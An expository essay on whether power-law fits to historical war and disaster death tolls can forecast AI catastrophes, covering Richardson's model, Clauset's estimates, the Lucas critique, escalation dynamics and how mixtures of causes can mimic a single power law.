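# Extrapolating historical catastrophe statistics to AI when the underlying process may have changed

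## What extrapolating from past death tolls assumes

A few very large events often account for most of the deaths from wars, epidemics and natural disasters. Statisticians use records of past events to fit a curve that relates the size of an event to how often events of that size occur. They can then extend the curve to estimate the probability of events larger than any on record.

Some forecasters now use curves fitted to past catastrophes to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe of a given size. They use historical data because AI has no record of mass death to fit a curve to. This method assumes that harm from AI comes from the process that produced the historical deaths, or from one that behaves like it.

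### Sizes, tails and power laws

A severity distribution gives the probability of each size of event, usually measured in deaths. Its tail covers the largest events, and the tail is heavy when those events, though rare, are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts the heights of men with the sizes of towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Wars are like towns in this respect. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002) reports that the two World Wars account for about 60 percent of all deaths in a catalogue of killings, from single murders upward, between about 1820 and 1950.

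Analysts usually model a heavy tail with a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) defines it by its probability density, so the chance that an event has a size very close to x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the density exponent. Few real quantities follow this rule at every size, so analysts also estimate a minimum size, x_min, above which it holds.

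Forecasters mostly want something slightly different, the chance that an event is *at least* as large as x. To get it, one adds up the density over all sizes from x upward, and that integration lowers the power by one:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

The tail exponent is a = α − 1. When a is smaller, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly as x grows, so the tail is heavier.

Under a power law, an event that has reached a given size above the minimum has a 10^−a chance of being at least ten times that size, whether the given size is ten thousand deaths or ten million. This makes extrapolation possible, because the slope among mid-sized events also applies to events larger than any yet seen. However, this is a property of the formula, and real catastrophes may not follow it beyond the largest one on record.

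### Richardson's two-part model

The standard example comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the statistics of what he called "deadly quarrels". His model has one part for when wars start and another for how large they become.

On the timing of wars, *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (Richardson, 1944) counts 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931, or about 0.69 a year, using a list compiled by the scholar Quincy Wright. It compares the yearly counts with the Poisson law, which describes events that have many opportunities to happen and a small chance of happening at each. Deaths by horse kick and the emission of alpha particles from radioactive substances both approximately follow this law.

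| Wars that began in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Number expected under the Poisson law | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

His explanation was that every year has the same large number k of occasions on which a war might break out, each with the same small probability p. The arrival rate is k times p.

The Poisson law fits Richardson's yearly counts of outbreaks well, but the fit depends on the length of the period. When he grouped the same outbreaks into blocks of 54 years, the counts ranged from 16 (1716 to 1769) to 54 (1824 to 1877). That spread is far too wide for a constant rate, so he rejected the Poisson law for blocks of that length. The yearly counts had hidden this variation. Yet when he divided the whole span of four centuries into halves, he found 143 outbreaks in the first and 156 in the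 second, and so no steady trend toward more or fewer wars.

Richardson graded each quarrel by the base-10 logarithm of its deaths, so a war with a million dead has magnitude 6. He found that the number of wars falls off as a power of their death toll, which means that of the wars reaching any given magnitude, the same fraction also reach the next one up. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky's *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals* traces this finding to his publications of 1948 and 1960.

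The generating process is the set of causes that determine how often events occur and how large they become. Richardson's model summarises what that process produces but leaves the causes almost entirely open. A single curve for wars of all sizes is weak evidence of a shared cause because, as Newman explains, many different mechanisms can produce a power law. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* nevertheless takes the curve to imply that there is no fundamental statistical difference between catastrophic wars and small ones. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) fit one tail to 565 conflicts over two thousand years but expressly decline to assume a single process behind them, asking how a rebellion in China in 755 could depend on the Arab siege of Constantinople in 717.

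An extrapolation needs stationarity, the assumption that the arrival rate and the severity distribution do not change over time. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, points out that Richardson's model is stationary, meaning that the rules that generate new wars stay fixed. Individual wars can still differ in every detail, as long as the odds remain the same.

Heavy tails make stationarity hard to judge by eye. Clauset imagines a country in which people's heights follow a power law with today's average. Anyone walking down a line of its inhabitants would pass long runs of people a few inches tall and, rarely, a giant. A long run without a giant would be very little evidence about whether the distribution had changed. The same difficulty underlies the dispute over whether the scarcity of large wars since 1945 reflects a real change or an ordinary lull. *Trends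 and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines that question with later data.

### One extrapolation worked through

Clauset uses the Correlates of War data, a standard catalogue that counts a conflict between states as a war once it has caused 1,000 battle deaths. It lists 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, with a new one every 1.91 years on average. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07.

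The tail exponent is therefore 0.53. A war that passes the threshold has about a 30 percent chance (10^−0.53) of being at least ten times the threshold size, or some 70,000 battle deaths. The chance of at least a hundred times the threshold is about 9 percent, and of a thousand times about 2.6 percent. Clauset counts 24 wars with 26,625 or more battle deaths, close to the 25 or so expected from the curve. This modest check confirms that the curve describes the wars used to fit it, but not that it describes any others.

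To turn these shares into a forecast one needs the arrival rate as well. If λ is the number of events per year above the threshold, the expected yearly number of events at least as large as x is

N(x) = λ (x / x_min)^−a

Here λ is about 0.28, or one war above the threshold every three and a half years. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, was about 2,400 times the threshold, and about 1.6 percent of wars above the threshold should be at least that large. Multiplying λ by that share gives one such war roughly every 220 years, or about a 37 percent chance of at least one in any given century. Clauset uses simulated histories instead of a single fitted line and puts the hundred-year chance at 43 percent.

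The estimate so far assumes stationarity, and it is imprecise even under that assumption. The share of wars as large as the Second World War drops below 1 percent if the tail exponent is 0.60 instead of 0.53, and rises to nearly 3 percent if it is 0.46. Both exponents are within the stated error.

The fitted line gives impossible results if it is extended far enough. About one war in 1,500 above the threshold would kill at least 7.2 billion people, the world population in 2015, and some would kill more people than exist. A tail exponent below 1 also implies an infinite average death toll. Cirillo and Taleb treat this as an artefact, since no event can kill more than everyone. They take the world population as a ceiling and apply a logarithmic transformation that leaves ordinary death tolls almost unchanged but stretches the range near the ceiling out to infinity. They then fit the tail to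 the transformed numbers and convert back. The average becomes finite, although for conflicts above their main threshold it is still about twice the average in the data. The analyst has to supply the ceiling from outside the data, because no war has come close enough to it for the limit to show in the observed death tolls.

### Three ways of writing one exponent

Anyone comparing published estimates has to check which parameter each one uses. Clauset reports the density exponent. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky plot the number of wars above each magnitude, and the slope of that plot is the tail exponent. Cirillo and Taleb report a shape parameter, ξ, which is the reciprocal of the tail exponent, so a larger value means a heavier tail.

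| Source | Reported value | Quantity | Tail exponent a | Chance of at least ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 1.53 | density exponent, a + 1 | 0.53 | about 30% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 1.50 | shape parameter, 1/a | 0.67 | about 22%, far out in the tail |

The two reported values are nearly equal, but they are different quantities. After conversion, the tails differ somewhat, which is unsurprising because one data set counts battle deaths in wars between states over two centuries and the other counts soldiers and civilians killed in conflicts of many kinds over twenty centuries. Cirillo and Taleb call ξ the tail exponent at one point, which invites the serious mistake of reading 1.50 as one. That would put the chance of a tenfold larger war at 3 percent instead of 22 percent.

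### From the record of war to AI

Forecasting future wars from past ones only requires assuming that the process behind them is stationary. Applying the same curve to AI requires several more assumptions, each of which can fail independently.

One assumption is that AI catastrophes will arrive about as often as the events in the record, or will make up some known share of them. Richardson's product of occasions and probability shows how this could be wrong. If the use of AI multiplies the occasions for disaster and nothing lowers the chance of disaster on each, the rate rises in proportion. The rate also depends on what counts as one event. Richardson entered the First World War in his timing data as five separate wars, while Cirillo and Taleb observe that historians have grouped many campaigns over two centuries as the Mongol invasions. Splitting an event into several raises the rate and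 reduces the size of each. The forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster counts one fault in thousands of copies of an AI system as one event or thousands.

Extrapolation also assumes that the shape of the distribution stays the same, including both the exponent and the threshold above which it applies. This is a strong assumption, because even among interstate wars, Clauset's power law does not hold below 7,061 battle deaths, and he suggests that smaller wars may arise from different processes.

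Extrapolating from past death tolls also assumes that harm can spread about as far as it did before. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a war in ancient Italy could reach Gaul but could not affect people in Australia, while a conflict in the Middle East today could in principle grow into a world war. The maximum death toll depends on how far harm can travel as well as on how many people are alive, and past tolls reflect how far past causes could reach.

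Finally, the forecaster must assume that AI adds no new source of catastrophe with its own rate and severity distribution. Clauset left civil wars out of his data on interstate wars because they have different causes and tend to be smaller, even though they are about three times as numerous and he admits his sample is small. If these two kinds of war are too different to share a distribution, a forecaster who applies the distribution for wars to AI needs to argue that AI catastrophes resemble wars more closely than civil wars resemble interstate wars.

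The process that generates catastrophes can change in how often events occur, how severe they are, or which causes exist. In the formula for N(x), changing the rate λ multiplies the forecast by the same factor at every size, while changing the exponent a has little effect near the threshold and a growing effect at larger sizes. A new cause adds a second term with its own rate and exponent, and no one can estimate either from the old record. A forecast can therefore remain accurate for every familiar kind of catastrophe and still leave out most of the risk.

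## Why a change of cause can change the tail

Economists have argued since the 1930s about when a relation fitted to past data will still hold after a change in the conditions that produced it. The best-known version is the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) objected to using large statistical models of the economy to compare the long-run effects of different policies. The equations in those models describe how people spend, invest and set prices. These choices depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations used to predict its effects.

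One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the historical pairing of high inflation with low unemployment and high output. In his model, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When a price rises more than a seller expected, it could mean stronger demand for those goods or a rise in all prices. The seller assumes some of each and produces a little more. Output therefore depends on surprise:

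output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If k is 0.5 and everyone expects 2 percent inflation because it has averaged that for decades, a year of 4 percent inflation raises output 1 percent above trend. A statistician who plots the record finds a stable line linking inflation to output. But a government that holds inflation at 4 percent permanently gets no extra output once sellers come to expect 4 percent. The slope k also falls if the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less to it.

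The resulting errors can be large. Lucas also compares an investment tax credit that firms believe is permanent with one that is usually off for five years and then on for one. He roughly estimates that switching on the temporary credit increases the capital firms want to hold by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one does, because firms have a reason to buy while it lasts.

Lucas exempted short-term forecasting from this criticism. Forecasters re-estimate their equations often and can track slowly drifting parameters for a few quarters without knowing the cause. Forecasting AI catastrophe from the record of wars is much more like the long-run policy comparisons he rejected, because it applies an old relation to conditions absent from the data. His argument is mainly about people who adapt, and people also adapt to danger, so the tolls of past disasters partly reflect the precautions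 of the time. He adds in a footnote that parameters can drift for other reasons, including technological change.

### Autonomy and invariance

Lucas claimed little originality for his critique. The idea goes back at least to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who wrote a memorandum on it for a 1938 conference in Cambridge. Frisch's term was "autonomy", and a contributor to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explains his original concept as a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

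In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) credits Frisch with the idea of autonomy and illustrates it with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The result would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but it would explain nothing about how the engine works and could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy than the pedal relation because they hold whatever happens to the car's parts.

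Haavelmo calls a relation "confluent" when it results from combining several others. Such a relation is usually less autonomous than the ones it combines, and never more so. A tail exponent fitted to death tolls is probably confluent. It combines into one number how quickly harm spreads, how soon someone stops it and how far it can reach, so a change in any of these could alter it.

Haavelmo also explains why a long record doesn't establish whether this has happened or will happen. He distinguishes a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it accounts for. A factor that hardly varied has almost no factual influence, however large its potential influence. In every past war, for example, people made the decisions to escalate. The speed of human decision-making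 could therefore greatly affect the size of wars and still account for little of the difference in size between them.

For the same reason, he treats autonomy and persistence as different properties. A relation is persistent if it held through the changes that actually occurred, and autonomous if it would also hold through changes that have not occurred. War statistics appear to have stayed stable through two centuries of new weapons, which is evidence of persistence but supports autonomy only for similar changes.

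Statisticians have since turned invariance into a method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from data gathered in several environments, such as an experiment with an intervention and one without. Once an analyst takes account of all the direct causes of an outcome, the remaining distribution of the outcome should be the same in every environment. In symbols, the outcome is

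Y = f(X_S, ε)

where X_S are the direct causes and ε is random noise. The causes may take quite different values from one environment to the next, but the function f and the distribution of the noise stay fixed. Variables that merely go along with the outcome generally lack this property. The method therefore searches for the sets of variables that make the outcome look the same everywhere and keeps the variables common to all of them.

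Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that disabled genes. The activity of one gene varied much more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, they could no longer detect a difference between the two settings. The second gene is thus a plausible cause of the changes in the first.

The method has two limits that also apply to historical death tolls. First, it cannot separate causes from mere correlates when all the environments are alike, because every relation then looks invariant. Different centuries could serve as environments for studying war, but they include only the variation that happened to occur. Second, the method assumes that no intervention acts directly on the outcome. If AI gave harm a new way to spread, that would change the function f, which the method requires to stay fixed.

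### The evidence that relations actually break

The Lucas critique shows only that a fitted relation *could* break, not that it has broken or will. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded how each one used it and what evidence it offered. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique.

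Ericsson and Irons also present a counterexample, the demand for money in the United Kingdom, using a test of "super exogeneity". This tests whether the parameters of a relation stay constant when its input variables start to behave differently. If interest rates or inflation follow a new pattern and the demand equation keeps its old coefficients, the Lucas critique does not apply to that equation. Ericsson and Irons report that many other studies reach similar results for other economic relations. Keynesian economists had already replied along these lines in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, they used econometric work to dismiss the critique as a general principle with no relevance to practical modelling.

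This is a serious reply, and it applies to claims about AI as well. The novelty of AI does not by itself make past statistics uninformative, since some fitted relations have held through other new developments. Still, these tests cover only policy changes made before the study, so they cannot show that a relation would survive a much larger change. Anyone who expects the tail to change should say which quantity will move, in which direction and by how much. That requires a model in which the tail exponent depends on something more basic.

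### Growth and stopping

In the simplest such model, harm grows at a constant proportional rate g until something stops it. Stopping occurs at a constant rate d, so the chance of stopping in any short interval doesn't depend on how long the harm has already lasted. The event's final size is the level of harm when growth stops.

If the harm starts at size x₀, its size after time t is

x(t) = x₀ e^(gt)

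It therefore reaches size x after a time

t = ln(x / x₀) / g

The chance that nothing has stopped it by then is e^(−dt). Substituting the time needed to reach x gives

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x₀)^(−d/g)

This is a power law with tail exponent a = d/g, where the starting size x₀ takes the place of the minimum size x_min. It arises because growing tenfold always takes the same amount of time, whether from a hundred deaths to a thousand or from a million to ten million. With a constant stopping rate, the chance of lasting that long is also always the same.

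Suppose growth and stopping both have a rate of 1 per month. Harm then grows by a factor of about 2.7 per month for one month on average, and the tail exponent is 1. The table shows what happens when the rates change.

| Case | Growth rate g | Stopping rate d | Tail exponent a = d/g | Chance of tenfold growth | Chance of thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
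| Growth doubles | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Growth and stopping both double | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Stopping doubles | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1% | 0.0001% |

When growth alone doubles, tenfold escalation becomes about three times as likely and thousandfold escalation about 32 times as likely. The chance of a millionfold escalation rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

In the third row of the table, containment speeds up as much as growth does, so the same escalations take half the time and the severity distribution does not change. A faster technology need not produce a heavier tail, and one that improved detection and response more than it sped up harm would make the tail thinner. Predicting AI's effect on the tail therefore requires considering both how quickly AI will act and how quickly people, or other AI systems, can stop it.

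The exponent can vary with size. If the growth rate g or the stopping rate d depends on how large the harm has already become, the ratio d/g at each size sets the slope of the tail there. For instance, if larger disasters provoke a stronger response, d rises with size and the tail becomes steeper further out. If they overwhelm the people who would respond, d falls and the tail becomes heavier at the largest sizes, where the record has the fewest events.

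In Frisch and Haavelmo's terms, the exponent is confluent, meaning that it depends on more basic quantities, here g and d. Two kinds of disaster can both have an exponent of 1 even if one takes years and the other takes hours, and death tolls alone would not distinguish them. A good power-law fit would not confirm the model either, because other mechanisms produce the same curve.

### Escalation in wars since 1946

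We can compare this reasoning with data on wars, because some records show how deaths built up during a conflict. In the preprint *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examine how wars reach their final size. A war can become large because it begins with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or becomes more intense as it goes on. The total death toll does not show which of these happened, so the researchers used the PRIO Battle Deaths data, which estimate battle deaths in each year of each conflict from 1946 to 2008. Their sample contains 299 civil wars with 1,714 years of fighting, but only 22 interstate wars with 119 years.

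The basic measure is the escalation factor, which is one year's deaths divided by the previous year's. A war that kills 1,000 people in its first year and then has escalation factors of 3 and 0.5 kills 3,000 in the second year and 1,500 in the third, for a total of 5,500.

In civil wars, 44 percent of the factors are exactly 1, meaning no change. This is partly an artefact, because the data often spread a multi-year total evenly across the years. The remaining factors are close to symmetric, so a tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next is about as likely as a tenfold fall. The authors estimate that each further year of war carries about a 10 percent risk that the fighting roughly doubles and about a 1 percent risk that it grows tenfold or more.

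Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less deadly the following year, and the tendency strengthens as the death toll rises. Clauset and colleagues find no such tendency in interstate wars, which remain about as likely to escalate as to calm down, whatever their size. This roughly matches the case described above, where the brake grows stronger with size in one kind of conflict but not in the other. But the interstate result rests on only 97 escalation factors from 18 wars, so a weak brake could easily have gone undetected.

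The study suggests several reasons for the difference. A civil war takes place within a single state, whose population limits how many people can fight and die. Rebels usually cannot tax or conscript as governments do. A war between states can also draw in allies and neighbours. If this explanation is right, civil wars in which the rebels came to act like a state, such as those in China and the United States, should have had more potential to escalate than other civil wars. The study proposes this comparison but does not carry it out.

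The study simulated civil wars to test whether escalation could account for their sizes. Each war's duration, first-year death toll and series of escalation factors were drawn at random from the historical values, with no fitted parameters. In a second simulation, every war stayed at its first-year intensity until it ended. The simulation with escalation matched the whole range of civil war sizes, while the constant-intensity one produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 battle deaths.

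The constant version also produced about the right number of the very largest civil wars. The authors regard this as misleading because that version omits the tendency of large civil wars to calm down. A model with the wrong mechanism can therefore match the largest events, which is a useful warning for anyone who works only with tails.

Interstate wars were harder to simulate because the yearly data contain too few of them. The simulations therefore used the escalation factors of civil wars, but left out the tendency of large conflicts to calm down. They also multiplied the first-year death tolls by 20 to reflect the greater scale of wars between states, and used the shorter durations typical of such wars. The results were then compared with the 95 interstate wars that Clauset had analysed.

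| Simulation of interstate wars | Result |
|---|---|
| No escalation | Too few large wars |
| Escalation factors as in civil wars | Heavy tail, but somewhat too few of the very largest wars |
| Amplified escalation | Close match to the sizes, and a fair match to the link between size and duration |
| Escalation with the longer durations of civil wars | Wars too large overall, but a tail of the same shape |

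The main text and the appendix describe the amplified version differently. The main text uses two independently drawn factors for each step, while the appendix squares a single factor, which gives wider swings. Squaring doubles the logarithm of every change, much as doubling g does in the growth-and-stopping model, and halves the tail exponent. The study gives the yearly factors a tail parameter of about 2. If that is a density exponent, the tail exponent is about 1 and squaring lowers it to about 0.5, close to the 0.53 that Clauset found for interstate wars. The match may be a coincidence, because a war's total also depends on its length and on several factors multiplied together.

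Clauset and colleagues conclude that escalation is both necessary and sufficient to explain how large wars become large. Their simulations are good evidence that it is sufficient. They are weaker evidence for the exact form it takes, since several versions fit the interstate record about equally well. The interstate simulations also use escalation factors from after 1945 to reproduce wars from as early as 1823, which assumes that the way fighting escalated was largely invariant over the whole period.

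Actual wars also depart from the simple model of steady growth followed by a sudden stop. In that model, an event's duration determines how many times larger it becomes. In the study, duration accounts for only 45 percent of the variation in the logarithm of deaths among interstate wars, and 30 percent among civil wars. The stopping rate, d, also changes over time. The study's fitted rates imply that a civil war has about a 43 percent chance of ending in each of its first few years, but only about a 9 percent chance in each year after that. If growth were steady, such a large fall in d would make the tail far heavier among long wars. Civil wars avoid this partly because the largest ones tend to de-escalate.

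The last row of the table goes against the simple model more directly. Longer wars mean a lower stopping rate, which should lower the exponent, but the simulated tail kept its shape. This is probably because simulated wars grow in random jumps, some enormous, so a single violent year can produce a very large war. For wars, the size of the jumps and whatever limits them at high intensity may matter more than the average time until peace.

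Even a model that reproduces past wars gives very wide forecasts for individual ones. When one such model simulated civil wars beginning in 2025 in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the death tolls fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

### What might stay the same under AI

The size of the world's population limits any death toll, and this limit is the safest feature to assume will stay the same when the cause changes. But knowing the limit gives a forecaster almost no information about the probabilities below it, because it has little effect until an event comes close to it. Suppose that an event's growth slows in proportion to the share of the population already dead. The chance of reaching a given death toll is then the power-law chance without the limit, multiplied by approximately (1 − share dead)^a, where a is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, the limit lowers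 the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by about 5 percent, and the chance of one that kills half by about 29 percent.

Human response times may also stay roughly the same, since people will still take time to notice a problem, agree on what it is and authorise someone to act. But faster-growing harm does more damage during the same delay. Suppose harm grows tenfold before anyone can intervene, and the rates of growth and stopping are equal afterwards. To reach a thousand times its starting size, the harm must then grow another hundredfold, which has a 1 percent chance.

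If the growth rate doubles, the harm grows a hundredfold during the same delay. That leaves only tenfold growth remaining, and the exponent falls to 0.5, so the chance rises to 32 percent. Doubling the stopping rate lowers it to 10 percent, still ten times the original figure. To return it to 1 percent, responders would also have to halve their delay. Automated monitoring and shutdown might achieve this, but the delay would then no longer reflect human response time.

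The speed of harm itself is a much weaker candidate. Clauset and colleagues expect large escalations in war to happen only occasionally because governments must build new capacity or take resources from civilian needs, which is politically and practically difficult to do year after year. Those obstacles limit g. An AI system that caused harm through computers already in operation might face few of them, while one that needed new factories or laboratories would face many.

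Copying could change the starting size as well as the growth rate. If the same fault took effect in a hundred copies of a system at once, an event could begin a hundred times larger. With a tail exponent of 0.5, any death toll well above the new starting size would then be ten times as likely, even if nothing else changed. But one correction may also stop all the identical copies, so copying can raise d too. The net effect depends on whether someone can find and distribute the correction before the harm has spread.

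Dependence on human participants may be the hardest of these quantities to judge. In the escalation study, the possible restraints on large civil wars are population, military capability, recruitment, bargaining, war fatigue and international pressure. Most of these work through people, who can refuse to fight, run out of money or decide to negotiate. Harm that needed fewer willing participants would weaken several of these restraints together, but some would remain if an AI system relied on people for electricity, repairs or physical work. We cannot learn from the record of war how much the tail depends on these restraints, because every war in it needed people to fight.

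## How pooling different causes can imitate a single law

Harm that grows steadily until something stops it follows a power law, but a power law can also appear when none of the causes behind a record produces one. Catalogues of disasters usually combine events from several processes, so the combined distribution is a mixture. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, a mixture can lie close to a straight line, the traditional sign of a power law. The line's slope then depends on which causes are in the record and in what proportions.

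### A power law made from thin tails

Suppose that each cause of disaster has an exponential severity distribution. The chance that an event exceeds x deaths is then

P(X > x | r) = e^(−rx)

where r is a rate specific to the cause, and the average death toll is 1/r. This tail is thin. An event more than ten times the average has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

Now let r vary between causes according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its density is

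f(r) = b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a)

where a sets the shape, b sets the scale, and the constant Γ(a) makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging the exponential tail over all the causes gives the pooled tail:

P(X > x) = [b^a / Γ(a)] ∫ r^(a−1) e^(−(b+x)r) dr

The integral, taken over all positive r, equals Γ(a) / (b + x)^a, so

P(X > x) = (b / (b + x))^a

This is an exact power law in the shifted size b + x, with tail exponent a. Plotted against x, the curve bends at sizes near b and straightens as x grows. Clauset and colleagues point out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a distribution of this form has no minimum size above which it follows an exact power law in x. Their method still recovers the exponent when the sample is large enough.

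With a = 1 and b = 1,000, the average rate is one per thousand deaths. The table compares the pool with a single cause at that rate.

| Deaths exceeded | Single cause averaging 1,000 deaths | Pool of causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

The pool has a heavy tail because a few causes with very low rates produce nearly all the largest events. Events above 100,000 deaths come mostly from causes that average roughly 100,000 deaths, and events above a million come mostly from causes that average roughly a million. The exponent therefore measures how common the low-rate causes are. It can't be used to infer how fast harm spreads or how soon anyone stops it.

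Suppose this pool excluded the roughly one in a thousand causes that average more than a million deaths. The chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths would fall by only about 10 percent, but the chance of exceeding ten million would fall by a factor of 22,000. A forecaster with a record of events below 100,000 deaths could hardly tell which of the two pools had produced it.

The gamma distribution is convenient because it makes the integral easy. Pueyo (2013), in *Idiosyncrasy as an explanation for power laws in nature*, makes more general assumptions. He considers quantities that depend on so many unrelated factors that they are effectively noise. The distribution of such a quantity should keep its form when the unit of measurement changes, and only a density proportional to 1/x does so. He found a distribution very close to this one in the thermal conductivities of 189 solid materials, where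 a shared process of self-organisation is hard to imagine. However, a density exponent of 1 means a tail exponent of 0, which gives a much heavier tail than the exponent of 0.53 for interstate wars, so the argument alone does not account for war.

### When one cause takes over the tail

Causes may also follow their own power laws, with different exponents. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case, using 2,369 intervals between the end of one conflict and the start of the next between the same two states, from 1816 to 2014. The pooled intervals fit a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3, over a range from 250 to 20,000 days. Seven pairs of states had enough intervals to analyse separately, and their exponents ranged from 0.96 for France and Germany to 2.17 for India and Pakistan. Each of these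 estimates uses only 20 to 39 intervals, although the differences persisted when the researchers resampled the data.

Okamoto and colleagues argue that a single power law can closely approximate a mixture of power laws. They compare the likelihood of the data under the mixture with the likelihood under a single law whose exponent is the weighted average of the components' exponents. They can calculate a lower bound on both likelihoods, and raising this bound as far as possible should bring the single law's likelihood closer to the mixture's.

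They acknowledge that the proof is not mathematically rigorous. This matters because the bound reaches its maximum when all the components have the same exponent, and then there is no mixture to approximate. Their pooled data are better evidence than the proof because they are probably a mixture and do look like a single law.

A close approximation within the data can still fail badly beyond them. Suppose a catalogue contains equal numbers of events from two causes with the same threshold, one with a tail exponent of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. If u is an event's size divided by the threshold, the pooled tail is

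P(U ≥ u) = ½ u^(−0.5) + ½ u^(−1.5)

and the heavier cause accounts for a share u / (u + 1) of the events beyond u.

An analyst who fits one power law to a large sample from this catalogue will get a tail exponent of 0.75. The standard estimator is the reciprocal of the average of ln(u), which is 2 for the heavier cause and 2/3 for the lighter one, and therefore 4/3 for the pool.

| Size relative to threshold | Actual chance of reaching it | Chance under the fitted law | Share of events from the heavier cause |
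|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4% | 17.8% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 3.2% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.56% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.003% | 99.9999% |

The fitted law's probability of an event at least ten times the threshold is nearly right, but its probability of one at least a million times the threshold is about 16 times too low. Its exponent describes neither cause, because it gives an event an 18 percent chance of being at least ten times the threshold, when the real chance is 32 percent for one cause and 3 percent for the other. The exponent also depends on the share of events from each cause. If the cause with the heavier tail supplied 80 percent of the events instead of half, the fitted exponent would fall to 0.58, although neither cause had changed.

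A heavy-tailed cause can dominate the largest events even when it is rare. If it supplies one event in a hundred, the fitted exponent is about 1.47, almost the same as the lighter cause alone would give. Yet the heavier cause still produces about 91 percent of the events beyond a thousand times the threshold, and the fitted law understates the chance of reaching a million times the threshold by a factor of more than 6,000. An analyst would have little reason to notice the heavier cause, because a catalogue of a hundred events would contain about one event from it, and half of such events are less than four times the threshold.

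If the heavier cause had not yet begun, the analyst would estimate an exponent of 1.5. More data from the lighter cause would make that estimate more precise but no more informative about the heavier cause.

### How statisticians test for a power law

A straight line on a log-log plot is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. Clauset and colleagues show that artificial samples of 100 events each look roughly straight whether they are drawn from a power law, an exponential distribution or a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve). Fitting the line by ordinary regression can also give a slope that is far off but has a small stated error.

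Their own procedure has three stages. The analyst first estimates the exponent and the minimum size x_min, choosing the x_min that minimizes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions for the data above x_min.

In the second stage, the analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits a new power law to each one. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with a power law.

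The third stage compares the power law with other distributions, such as the log-normal and the exponential. The analyst calculates the likelihood of the data under each, then checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had linked to power laws. Seventeen passed the second stage, but only the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* gave truly convincing support for a power law over the alternatives. Another data set covered 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations. The power law passed with a p-value of 0.20, and the data clearly ruled out an exponential distribution. The log-normal fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference was well within chance. Terrorist attacks gave a similar result, even with 547 attacks above the minimum size.

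The choice of curve matters for forecasting because, as Clauset and colleagues warn, two curves that fit the data equally well can give enormously different predictions for events far outside the data's range.

Small samples are one reason these tests miss wrong models. With 100 events or fewer, the procedure typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential or a log-normal distribution. Estimating the minimum event size, x_min, adds to the problem because the procedure discards all events below it. This can remove the part of the record that fits worst and leave fewer events for detecting a poor fit in the rest.

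The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is also insensitive to differences at the extremes, where both cumulative curves approach their limits. In the two-cause catalogue above, the largest gap between the actual tail and the fitted law is about 6 percentage points, at roughly twice the threshold. A sample of 100 events often strays that far from its fitted curve by chance. The 16-fold error at a million times the threshold corresponds to a gap of less than 0.05 percentage points. A test based on this distance therefore mostly checks the fit for smaller events, rather than for the largest events that matter in forecasting catastrophes.

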